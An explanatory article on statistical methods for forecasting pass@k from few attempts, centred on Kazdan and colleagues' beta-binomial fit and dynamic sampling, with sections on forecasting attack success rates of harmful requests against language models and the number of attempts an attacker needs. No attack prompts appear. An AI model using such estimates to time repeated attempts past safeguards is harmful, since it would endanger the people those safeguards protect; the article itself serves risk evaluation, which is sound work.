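# Predicting pass@k from few samples: the method of Kazdan and colleagues (2025)

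## What is pass@k, and why does it often follow a power law?

Pass@k is the expected share of problems in a benchmark that an AI model solves at least once in k independent attempts at each. Researchers use it mostly where a program can check the answer, as with code that must pass a set of tests. They also use it to study misuse, where a "success" means that the model complies with a harmful request. Measuring pass@k directly takes at least k attempts on every problem, which requires a lot of computation when k is in the thousands.

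In October 2025, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University, the University of Toronto and EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, proposed a method that needs fewer attempts. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* considers an evaluator who can make B attempts in total across m problems and wants to predict pass@k for k far above B/m. The evaluator must choose how to divide the attempts among the problems and what to fit to the results. With 10,000 attempts and 100 problems, for example, B/m is 100, and the evaluator wants to know pass@1,000 or pass@10,000. Such predictions matter to a company with hundreds of millions of daily users, who will run into behaviour too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred attempts.

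The method rests on earlier work about how pass@k grows with k. That work includes separate explanations of the growth curve by two of the co-authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Noam Levi.

### Definition and direct measurement

Take a single problem and let p be its single-attempt success rate, the true probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So for one problem

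pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and for a benchmark pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. The averaging has to come last. Averaging the success rates first and putting the result into the formula gives a number that is too high whenever the problems differ in difficulty, and for large k it can be far too high.

Nobody observes p itself, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from counts of successes. The obvious way, which Sumith Kulal and colleagues used in 2019, is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and count the problems with at least one success. That estimate is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, replaced it when they tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems. They drew 200 attempts per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. With s successes in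 b attempts, their estimate for one problem is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k),

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of b. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts, and k is 5. Of the 252 groups of five, 126 miss the one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the true success rate. A simpler method is to put the observed success rate, here 0.1, in place of p, which gives 41%. Chen and colleagues found that this method consistently underestimates pass@k, and that some gap remains even with more than five times k attempts.

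But the formula only works up to k = b. For larger k, b attempts contain no groups of size k, so both C(b − s, k) and C(b, k) are zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. An evaluator who spreads B attempts evenly over m problems can therefore measure pass@k only up to k = B/m. Estimating it for larger k requires extrapolation, based on some idea of the shape of the curve.

### The power law in repeated sampling

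Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) provided the first systematic evidence about that shape in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks. The gains were large, especially for weak models. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

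These figures assume a checker that can recognise a correct answer. Without one, most of the gain from extra attempts disappears. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. When Brown and colleagues picked one final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

They also found that a simple formula described many of the curves. In the notation of later papers it reads

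−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with positive constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly the same as the failure rate, 1 − pass@k (at 90% it is 0.105 against 0.1). In that range every tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same factor, 10^b.

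The fit was uneven. Brown and colleagues described their law as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of formal proofs visibly departs from it. The Pythia models solved no competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so there was no curve to fit. But a separate group found the same power law outside mathematics and code, in attack success rates, which measure the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

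### How exponential curves average to a power law

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) spelled out why this is odd: the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. After k attempts it is (1 − p)^k, so each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts. Under a power law with b = 0.35, the total number of attempts must grow about sevenfold for each halving. Schaeffer and colleagues checked real data, including the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems, and found that failure fell exponentially on the individual problems while the average across them followed a power law.

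A benchmark of two problems, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.01, shows why pass@k grows slowly. After 10 attempts, the model has a 99.9% chance of having solved the first problem and a 9.6% chance of having solved the second, so pass@10 is about 55%. After 100 attempts, the chance for the second has risen to 63%, and pass@100 is about 82%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the hard problem, because the easy one had less than a tenth of a percentage point left to gain after 10 attempts.

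Two problems are not enough to produce a power law, though, because past a few dozen attempts the average failure rate is half of 0.99^k, which is exponential again. To keep the failure rate falling more slowly than an exponential, the benchmark needs a third problem with a success rate of perhaps one in ten thousand, then a harder one, and so on. Roughly, after k attempts a model has solved the problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k and failed those with p well below it. The failure rate is then about the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, so does the failure rate.

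The exact version takes a few lines, and Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Call the way success rates are spread over the problems the difficulty distribution, and suppose that near zero its density is close to c·p^(b − 1), for positive constants c and b. The failure rate at k is the integral of (1 − p)^k times that density. Substitute p = z/k. For large k the factor (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), the powers of k come out in front, and what remains is

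1 − pass@k ≈ c·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, here just a constant. The simplest case is a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then b = 1, and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

The result depends only on the density near zero. The mix of moderately easy and very easy problems affects only the early part of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the aggregate curve follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b − 1), which is what they mean by a heavy left tail.

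The power law doesn't always hold. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that failure falls faster than any power of k if the density vanishes quickly enough near zero. One of the exceptions in the misuse data fits this account. For an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate climbed faster than a power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the average down. A finite benchmark also cannot follow a power law forever. Eventually its hardest problem accounts for almost all the remaining failures, and the curve becomes exponential, or flat if the model can never solve that problem.

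It is less clear why benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty, and also that researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern. If either conjecture is right, the tail depends a good deal on how people build and choose benchmarks, and a new benchmark might not have such a tail.

This explanation also suggested a better way to forecast pass@k, which is to estimate the difficulty distribution and calculate the curve from it instead of fitting a line to the first part of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that this method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of ordinary regression, which they equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times less computation. They measured this improvement on synthetic data with a known exponent. On real data, they compared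 the two methods only with all the samples available, and the estimates broadly agreed. The exponent alone is also not enough for a forecast, because it gives the eventual slope of the curve but not its height at any particular k.

### Levi's model

Kazdan and colleagues name a slightly older paper as their inspiration. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, assumed a specific form for the difficulty distribution: the beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1)·(1 − p)^(β − 1). Near zero the second factor hardly matters, so α plays the part of b and the failure rate falls as k^(−α). (Levi works with failure probabilities instead of success rates, which swaps the two letters: the exponent in that paper is β.) The beta distribution also gives the whole curve in closed form, and not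 only its far end:

1 − pass@k = Γ(β + k)·Γ(α + β) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k)].

Levi multiplied pass@k by a ceiling below 1, to allow for problems that a real model never solves, and fitted the result to the curves of Brown and colleagues. In the success-rate notation used here, the fitted α was around 0.35 and β was between 2 and 20. An α below 1 means that the density grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, so very hard problems are common.

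With α = 0.35, β = 5 and no ceiling, the average single-attempt success rate is 6.5%, but about 17% of the problems have a rate below one in a thousand. The table compares pass@k on this benchmark with pass@k on one where every problem has a success rate of exactly 6.5%.

| Attempts k | pass@k, all problems equally hard | pass@k, beta distribution (0.35, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 49% | 33% |
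| 100 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 93% |

We cannot distinguish these two benchmarks from one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, the model solves nearly every problem on one but still fails a third of the problems on the other.

Other studies have found exponents of this size. Meir, Levi and colleagues measured the exponent for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the programming problems written by Chen's group, and two methods both gave 0.34. They also point out that if the exponent is below 1 and the power law continues indefinitely, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite. The exponent is probably not a fixed property of a benchmark. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified model of fine-tuning in which the exponent grows with the amount of training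 data, then levels off at a limit set by the difficulty of the task.

A good fit does not establish that success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution. Levi also fitted the same curves with a model in which every problem has the same failure probability but successive attempts are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the last. This model also described the data well for large k. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that even if attempts are independent, a fixed number of them per problem cannot determine the shape of the distribution's tail near zero, so that shape has to be assumed. Kazdan and colleagues keep the assumptions of independent attempts and a beta distribution, but change how the evaluator collects the data and fits the distribution's two parameters.

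## How does the method turn a few samples into a forecast?

Kazdan and colleagues developed their method because they saw faults in two older ways of extrapolating pass@k. One is to fit a straight line to the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes, and the other is the distribution fit of Schaeffer and colleagues.

### Fitting a straight line

Suppose an evaluator has made 100 attempts at every problem. Chen and colleagues' formula then estimates pass@k for every k from 1 to 100. The evaluator plots these estimates against k on logarithmic axes, fits a line by least squares and extends it to, say, k = 10,000.

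The formula calculates all hundred points on this plot from only one observed number per problem, the count of successes. With one success in ten attempts, it gives 10% for pass@1, 20% for pass@2, and so on up to 100% for pass@10. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if a problem has some successes and some failures, its estimate at one k determines its estimates at all the others. Linear regression assumes independent errors, but here a single lucky success on a hard problem raises the whole curve, so the points can lie close to a line even when that line is in the wrong place.

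Ordinary least squares also gives every point the same weight, as if all were equally noisy. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the regression works with logarithms. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of one percentage point, while the estimate of pass@100 can only be 0 or 100% and has a standard deviation of 48 points. But averaged over many such problems, the noise in log(pass@k) is slightly smaller at k = 100 than at k = 1. In log(−log(pass@k)), the quantity that follows a straight line under Brown and colleagues' law, the noise is about eight times larger at k = 100.

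The curve may also not be a power law, as with the attacks on Llama 3 8B. And even if it becomes one eventually, the early part can have the wrong slope. Suppose that

−log(pass@k) = k^(−1) + 0.1·k^(−0.25).

The k^(−1) term is larger than the other term until k reaches about 20, and smaller after that. A line through pass@1 (33%) and pass@10 (86%) gives a forecast of 99.96% for k = 10,000. The true value is 99.0%, so the model leaves over 20 times as many problems unsolved as the line predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a similar difficulty in scaling laws for training, where researchers often leave out the smallest models before fitting a curve.

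Under Brown and colleagues' law, pass@k equals exp(−a·k^(−b)), which stays below 1 however large k becomes. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues write down instead makes log(pass@k) a linear function of log k, so if the line rises, its forecast eventually exceeds 1. They report that this often happened, and that they clipped these forecasts to 1 before calculating errors.

The two forms can give very different forecasts. On the benchmark in the earlier table, with α = 0.35 and β = 5, pass@1 is 6.5% and pass@10 is 33%. A line through these two values in log(pass@k) predicts 166% for k = 100. A line through the same two values in log(−log(pass@k)) predicts 64% for k = 100, 83% for k = 1,000 and 93% for k = 10,000, against true values of 66%, 85% and 93%. Both lines would do worse on real data, which are noisy. But a regression that predicts impossible success rates is a weak baseline,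 and its failures are not equally strong evidence against the law that Brown and colleagues proposed.

### Fitting a binned distribution

A limited number of attempts gives only a coarse measure of a model's success rate on a problem. With 100 attempts, the observed rate moves in steps of 0.01. If the model fails all 100, the evaluator cannot tell a rate of 0.005 from a rate of 0.00001, but does know how many problems had this result. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore divide the range of success rates into bins one step wide and count the problems in each bin. They then fit the distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

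Besides α and β, their distribution has a scale parameter, which squeezes it into a range from 0 to some maximum below 100%. They added this parameter because an ordinary beta distribution extends up to a success rate of 100%, but the highest single-attempt success rates in their data were typically between 1% and 10%. Kazdan and colleagues call the way this parameter was estimated "unprincipled" and leave it out of their own main method. They probably lose little by this, because a large β has much the same effect. With α = 0.35 and β = 200, for instance, the average success rate is 0.17% and hardly any problem has a rate above 5%.

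Kazdan and colleagues say Schaeffer's group used the bins because it could not find a workable formula for the likelihood of the raw counts under a scaled beta distribution. But Schaeffer and colleagues say they used them because the measurement was coarse, and their appendix contains an exact formula for that likelihood. Kazdan and colleagues derive another formula, a sum of terms with alternating signs, which needs careful programming because large terms nearly cancel.

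A more serious problem is that the binned fit treats observed success rates as the true ones. Suppose every problem on a benchmark has p = 0.2 and the evaluator makes ten attempts at each. By chance, about 11% of the problems will show no success. The fit will then tend to put about 11% of its probability between 0 and 0.1, even though no problem has a success rate in that range. Other problems will look easier than they are, but this doesn't offset the error, because the model is already practically certain to solve a problem with a rate of 0.2 in 1,000 attempts.

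Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit consistently underestimated pass@k for large k, as one would expect if it contained too many hard problems. Bad luck in the samples may not be the whole explanation, because on a benchmark with many success rates far below 0.1, a few lucky successes would push the fit toward higher estimates.

### The beta-binomial fit

The new estimator allows for differences in difficulty between problems and for luck within each problem. Kazdan and colleagues assume that the single-attempt success rates follow a beta distribution across problems, and that the number of successes on each problem is binomial. If p were known, the probability of s successes in b attempts would be C(b, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(b − s). Since nobody knows p, they average this probability over the beta distribution. The powers of p and 1 − p combine, and the result is

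P(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s)·Be(α + s, β + b − s) / Be(α, β),

where Be(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x − 1)·(1 − p)^(y − 1) from 0 to 1. This is the beta-binomial model. The evaluator calculates this probability for every problem, multiplies the results together, and has a computer search for the α and β that make the product as large as possible.

The forecast comes from the same formula. A problem remains unsolved after k attempts if it has zero successes in k attempts, so setting s = 0 and b = k gives

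pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β).

This is Levi's formula without the ceiling, written with beta functions instead of gamma functions. As k grows, the ratio Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k) in that formula approaches k^(−α), so

1 − pass@k ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·k^(−α).

Unlike the regression, this fit doesn't require the measured part of the curve to be straight already. It gives the curve's slope and also the leading constant, which determines the curve's height.

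If the distribution has α = 0.5 and β = 1, the share of problems with a success rate below p is √p, so 10% of problems have a rate below 0.01 and 1% have a rate below 0.0001. The formula then gives a pass@1 of 33%, a pass@100 of about 91% and a pass@1,000 of about 97%.

Under the same distribution, a problem has a 27% chance of showing no success in ten attempts. The method needs no bins because the beta-binomial formula averages over all the success rates that could have produced ten failures, including fairly high ones, rather than setting p to zero. Fitting the beta density directly to observed rates would fail for problems with no successes, since the density is infinite at zero if α is below 1.

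The number of problems with no successes can be strong evidence for one forecast over another. With α = 1 and β = 2, pass@1 is again 33%, but only 17% of problems would show no success in ten attempts, and pass@1,000 is 99.8%. Suppose the evaluator tries 100 problems ten times each and 27 of them show no success. Even ignoring how often the model solved the others, this result is about 29 times as probable under the distribution with α = 0.5 as under this one. So 1,000 attempts in total can distinguish between two forecasts whose failure rates at k = 1,000 differ by a factor of 14. However, the comparison only considers beta distributions, and ten attempts per problem give almost no direct information about success rates like 0.0001.

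Kazdan and colleagues partly credit their gains to general properties of maximum likelihood, including unbiasedness, which they attribute to their model being an exponential family. This claim is too strong because the beta-binomial is not an exponential family, although the beta distribution is, and maximum-likelihood estimates are usually somewhat biased when data are limited.

### Dynamic sampling

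Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, a method they call dynamic sampling. If several problems are tied, they choose the one with the fewest attempts, and if there is still a tie, they choose at random. Giving every problem the same number of attempts would waste many of them. Once a model has solved a problem in three of five attempts, for example, it will almost certainly solve it within 1,000, and a more precise success rate barely changes the forecast.

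With 100 problems and a budget of 1,000 attempts, an even split gives each problem ten attempts. Suppose 90 of the problems have a success rate of 0.5, and the other ten are so hard that the model never solves them within the budget. Dynamic sampling uses about two attempts on each easy problem before its first success, or 180 in total, and the remaining 820 go to the hard problems, which get 82 each. If ten problems were easy and 90 were hard, each hard problem would get about 11 attempts, hardly more than under an even split. Kazdan and colleagues likewise find that dynamic sampling has little or no advantage when most problems are hard. It helps most when difficulty is spread evenly or when a few problems are much harder than the rest.

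Unequal numbers of attempts would distort a simpler estimate. If an evaluator stops sampling a problem after its first success, the observed success rate is too high on average. For a problem with a true success rate of 10%, the observed rate averages 26%.

Stopping at a success doesn't change which values of α and β maximise the likelihood. The probability of six failures followed by a success is p·(1 − p)^6, whether the evaluator planned seven attempts or stopped because of the success. The binomial formula gives 7p·(1 − p)^6, but the extra factor of 7 does not depend on α or β, so the same values maximise both expressions. The choice of which problem to try next depends only on earlier outcomes, so it also contributes a factor without α or β. The evaluator can therefore enter each problem with its own number of attempts.

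The same reasoning applies to some of the misuse data that Schaeffer and colleagues used, in which testers stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested correcting for this stopping rule by replacing the beta-binomial with a related model, the beta-negative binomial. In principle, though, both models give the same maximum-likelihood values of α and β.

Kazdan and colleagues also prove that as the budget grows, the fitted α and β approach the values one would get from the true success rates. The forecast can still be wrong if those rates don't follow a beta distribution. The proof also requires every problem to keep producing successes. Impossible problems never produce any, so once every other problem has one success, all further attempts go to the impossible ones.

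### The best allocation in theory

To support their rule, Kazdan and colleagues work out the best allocation for a simpler estimator, which puts the observed success rate s/b in place of p in (1 − p)^k. A small error in p changes (1 − p)^k by about k·(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. The variance of s/b is p·(1 − p)/b. Squaring the multiplier and combining the two gives a variance of about

k²·p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1) / b

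for each problem. Write this as v/b. With a fixed total budget, the sum over all problems is smallest when one more attempt would reduce the variance by the same amount on every problem. That amount is about v/b², so b must be proportional to √v. The factor k is common to all problems, which leaves

b proportional to √(p·(1 − p)^(2k − 1)).

This peaks where the derivative of its logarithm is zero, which gives 1/p = (2k − 1)/(1 − p), so p = 1/(2k). For a forecast at k = 1,000, the problems that should get the most attempts are those with a success rate of 0.0005. The model will almost certainly solve much easier problems within 1,000 attempts and almost certainly fail much harder ones, so there is less to learn about either.

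Dynamic sampling allocates attempts differently. In the long run, it brings all solvable problems to about the same number of successes, so the number of attempts at each is proportional to 1/p. The table compares the two allocations for k = 1,000, relative to the number of attempts at a problem with p = 0.0005.

| Single-attempt success rate | Best allocation for the simpler estimator | Dynamic sampling in the long run |
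|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

Both the formula and dynamic sampling shift attempts away from easy problems. As p falls below 0.0005, the formula assigns fewer attempts, while dynamic sampling assigns more. They differ most on impossible problems, which get no attempts under the formula but keep getting them under dynamic sampling.

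Further attempts at such problems are useful because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows p, but an evaluator who has seen only failures can't tell whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. Kazdan and colleagues give the example of an artificial benchmark on which half the problems have a success rate of 0.3 and the other half are impossible. Pass@k can never rise above 50% on this benchmark, but with too few attempts at the impossible problems, their estimator predicts that the model will eventually solve some of them.

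The formula is also accurate only when the number of attempts per problem is much larger than k, and here the number is far smaller. With ten attempts and k = 1,000, the simpler estimator predicts almost certain failure if no attempt succeeded and almost certain success if one did. The calculation explains why easy problems need few attempts, but it does not show that dynamic sampling is the best rule for the beta-binomial fit.

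## How accurate are the forecasts?

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on attempts that other researchers had recorded. Brown and colleagues had published outcomes for MATH and for Code Contests, a set of competition programming problems, and John Hughes and colleagues had done the same for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. These records give the number of successes in 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems, for three to six models per benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues forecast pass@k from a small part of the attempts and compared the result with pass@k calculated from all of them.

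The score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and measured pass@k. An MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points, and an MSE of 0.0001 to 1 percentage point.

### Tests on recorded attempts

In the main comparison, the evaluator has 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per problem. Chen and colleagues' formula works only for k up to 78, so pass@k for larger k, up to 10,000, is forecast. Measuring pass@10,000 directly takes 1.28 million attempts, so the forecast uses 1/128 of the computation.

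Kazdan and colleagues report that their method had the lowest error at almost every combination of budget and k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', so its typical error was about a third as large or smaller.

The regression can forecast pass@k values above 100%, which are impossible. Clipping these forecasts to 100% would make the regression's measured accuracy depend heavily on the model. On MATH at k = 10,000, a clipped forecast would miss the measured value by less than two percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 43 for Pythia-160M. The forecast would be 100% for both, so it would contain no information about either model.

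The measured values also have some noise. At k = 10,000, with 10,000 recorded attempts, the measured pass@k is the share of problems with at least one success. Suppose ten of the 128 problems have a success rate of 0.0001. Each has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success, so the number that count as solved would vary by about 1.5, or 1.2 points of pass@k, if someone repeated the whole recording. Even a perfect forecast would then have an MSE of about 0.00014, so very small differences between methods at this end of the curve mean little.

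The budgets range from 10 to 10,000 total attempts in the first version of the paper and from 10 to 1,000 in the revised one, although the main figure still uses 10,000. The bottom of either range is too low for the method to work. Dynamic sampling tries every problem once before it tries any problem twice, so with 128 attempts or fewer, no problem gets more than one. The likelihood then depends only on the average success rate, α/(α + β). If that average is 20%, α = 0.1 and β = 0.4 fit the data exactly as well as α = 10 and β = 40, and the pair the computer returns depends on where its search starts. The first pair gives a pass@1,000 of about 60%, and the second gives practically 100%.

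The revised version also adds simulations in 32 artificial settings and results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs. MiniF2F is a useful addition because it is the benchmark where one of Brown and colleagues' curves visibly departed from a power law.

### Separating the fit from the sampling rule

The comparison on real data varies both the fitting method and the sampling. The beta-binomial fit uses dynamic sampling, while the regression and the binned fit use an even split. Kazdan and colleagues say that the gain from dynamic sampling alone is hard to isolate on these benchmarks, so they turn to simulations. In one of them, 64 problems have success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator uses 256 attempts to forecast pass@1,000. The table gives the MSE, with the corresponding typical error in brackets.

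| Fit | Even split | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned | 0.0302 (17 points) | 0.0026 (5 points) |
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 (0.4 points) | 0.000006 (0.2 points) |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the fit. With an even split, replacing the binned fit with the beta-binomial fit reduces the MSE by a factor of almost 1,800. Adding dynamic sampling reduces it by a further factor of three, but the confidence intervals of the two beta-binomial results overlap, so this second gain could be due to chance. Dynamic sampling improves the binned fit more clearly, but its MSE is still far higher than that of the beta-binomial fit.

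The simulation is favourable to the beta-binomial fit, though, because an even spread of success rates is a beta distribution (α = β = 1), which makes the model's main assumption true by construction. Also, the true pass@1,000 is 99.9%, so always answering 100%, without collecting any data, would give an MSE of 0.000001 against the whole distribution, or about 0.000009 against the 64 problems actually drawn. Either figure is about as good as the best result in the table. The simulation shows that the binned fit fails badly with four attempts per problem, but it is a weak test of the beta-binomial fit's precision.

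Kazdan and colleagues ran a harder simulation on the half-easy, half-impossible benchmark, with 100 problems and k = 1,000. As the budget grew, the forecasts improved only slowly with an even split, but quickly approached the true value of 50% with dynamic sampling. No beta distribution describes this benchmark, because under any of them pass@k eventually reaches 100%. But dynamic sampling gives each impossible problem about twice as many attempts as an even split would. As the number of failed attempts on each of these problems gets closer to k, the forecast depends less on the assumed distribution.

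Dynamic sampling also did much better when one problem had a success rate of 0.0001 and all the others had rates between 0.1 and 0.3. So it seems worth using in case a benchmark contains a few extremely hard problems, even if it adds little on the paper's benchmarks.

Unbiasedness cannot explain the gains that Kazdan and colleagues partly attribute to it, because no estimate of pass@k from fewer than k attempts is unbiased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows this using a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov. With b attempts at a problem, the average of any estimate is a sum of terms like p^s·(1 − p)^(b − s), which is a polynomial in p of degree at most b. The target, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p if k is larger than b. This is why Chen and colleagues' formula stops at k = b. A forecast for larger k has to get the missing information from an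 assumption about the difficulty distribution.

### Forecasting attack success rates

The tests so far come from the people who proposed the method. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted the same beta-binomial model to attack success rates, a method they call SABER. They recorded 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for 12 combinations of an attack method, a target model and a classifier that judged the responses. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

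On average the forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.) The baseline uses the observed success rate in place of p, which Chen and colleagues had already shown gives estimates that are too low, so beating it is not very impressive. But Feng and colleagues also fitted a straight line in the form Brown and colleagues proposed, which is a fairer comparison than the regression Kazdan and colleagues used. The straight line still had larger errors than SABER in both settings they compared.

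SABER's usual forecast does not take the whole curve from the fitted distribution. Under a beta distribution, the failure rate at large k is roughly a constant times k^(−α). Dividing the failure rate at N attempts by the failure rate at n attempts cancels the constant, so

failure rate at N ≈ (failure rate at n)·(n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues measure the failure rate at n attempts directly and take only α from the beta-binomial fit, so they no longer need β. They call this the anchored estimator. Suppose 80% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts divides the remaining 20% by 10^0.3, or about 2, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%.

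Anchoring helps when the beta distribution is only approximately right, because the forecast starts from a measured point and any error in the fitted curve's height at n cancels out. It usually gave the lowest error of the variants tested. But it needs n attempts at every request, and dynamic sampling makes only a few attempts at easy ones, so an evaluator cannot easily use both. When Feng and colleagues gave the requests random, unequal numbers of attempts with the same average, the errors increased. This result doesn't count against dynamic sampling, because dynamic sampling doesn't assign the extra attempts at random.

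Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. Underestimates are more worrying here than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Kazdan and colleagues say they have yet to explain this bias.

Errors look larger when predicting how many attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take for 95% of requests to succeed at least once. For the three combinations they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The success rate rises fairly slowly by that point, so a small error in the predicted rate leads to a larger error in the predicted number of attempts.

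They also checked whether the beta distribution fitted the counts. Nine combinations passed at the usual 5% level. The other three had borderline results, or more requests with success rates near 0% or 100% than the distribution predicts. One of these three produced the worst forecast, but the other two missed by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 can apparently be accurate even when the assumed shape is somewhat wrong. However, that is a tenfold extrapolation, and the main comparison in Kazdan's paper extrapolates 128-fold.

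How an evaluator divides a fixed budget of attempts among problems seems to have only a small effect on accuracy. With about 8,000 attempts, the average error was between 2.1 and 2.3 points whether 40 requests got 200 attempts each or all 159 got 50. With about 800 attempts, it was still only 3.0 to 3.5 points. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and no limit on the number of problems, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Evaluators who can find more problems may do better to add them than to make more attempts at the ones they have.

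### Forecasts from five attempts per task

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested many more models over a shorter range. They used 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded attempts per task, and made forecasts from as few as five attempts. Their difficulty distribution is a weighted sum of up to four beta distributions, and they chose how many to use with a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. In 95% of the fits the result was a single beta distribution, so in practice this is mostly a test of the plain beta-binomial model with an even split.

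The table shows average errors in percentage points. "Observed rates" is the same baseline as in SABER, and "direct formula" is Chen and colleagues' formula. The last two columns average over only the tested cases where k was at most the number of attempts.

| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Pass@60 from 5 attempts: observed rates | Pass@60 from 5 attempts: beta fit | k within the attempts: direct formula | k within the attempts: beta fit |
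|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 20 models | 30 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Competition mathematics, 4 models | 30–53 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Graduate-level questions, 4 models | 3,600 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The beta fit extrapolates much better than the baseline, but it is less accurate than the direct formula where no extrapolation is necessary. The second comparison is a little unfair to the beta fit, because the reference values come from applying the direct formula to all 80 attempts, so with 80 attempts that formula matches the reference by definition. Tironi and colleagues still draw a sensible conclusion from it, recommending the direct formula up to the number of attempts and the fitted distribution beyond that.

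Their results also show that a wrong shape can go unnoticed when there are few attempts per question. On the 3,600 graduate-level questions, the criterion always selected a single beta distribution when there were five attempts per question. With 35 or more, it selected two or more beta distributions in three quarters of the fits. Five attempts contain too little information to reveal the difference, because the probabilities of the possible success counts depend only on the averages of p, p², …, p⁵, and many distributions share those five averages. In this case the single beta distribution still forecast pass@60 to within 1.6 points on average.

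Results on programming benchmarks are more mixed. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues tested related models on benchmarks including Code Contests and the problems written by Chen's group. They found that the results depended on the benchmark's difficulty, with trade-offs where single-attempt success rates were low.

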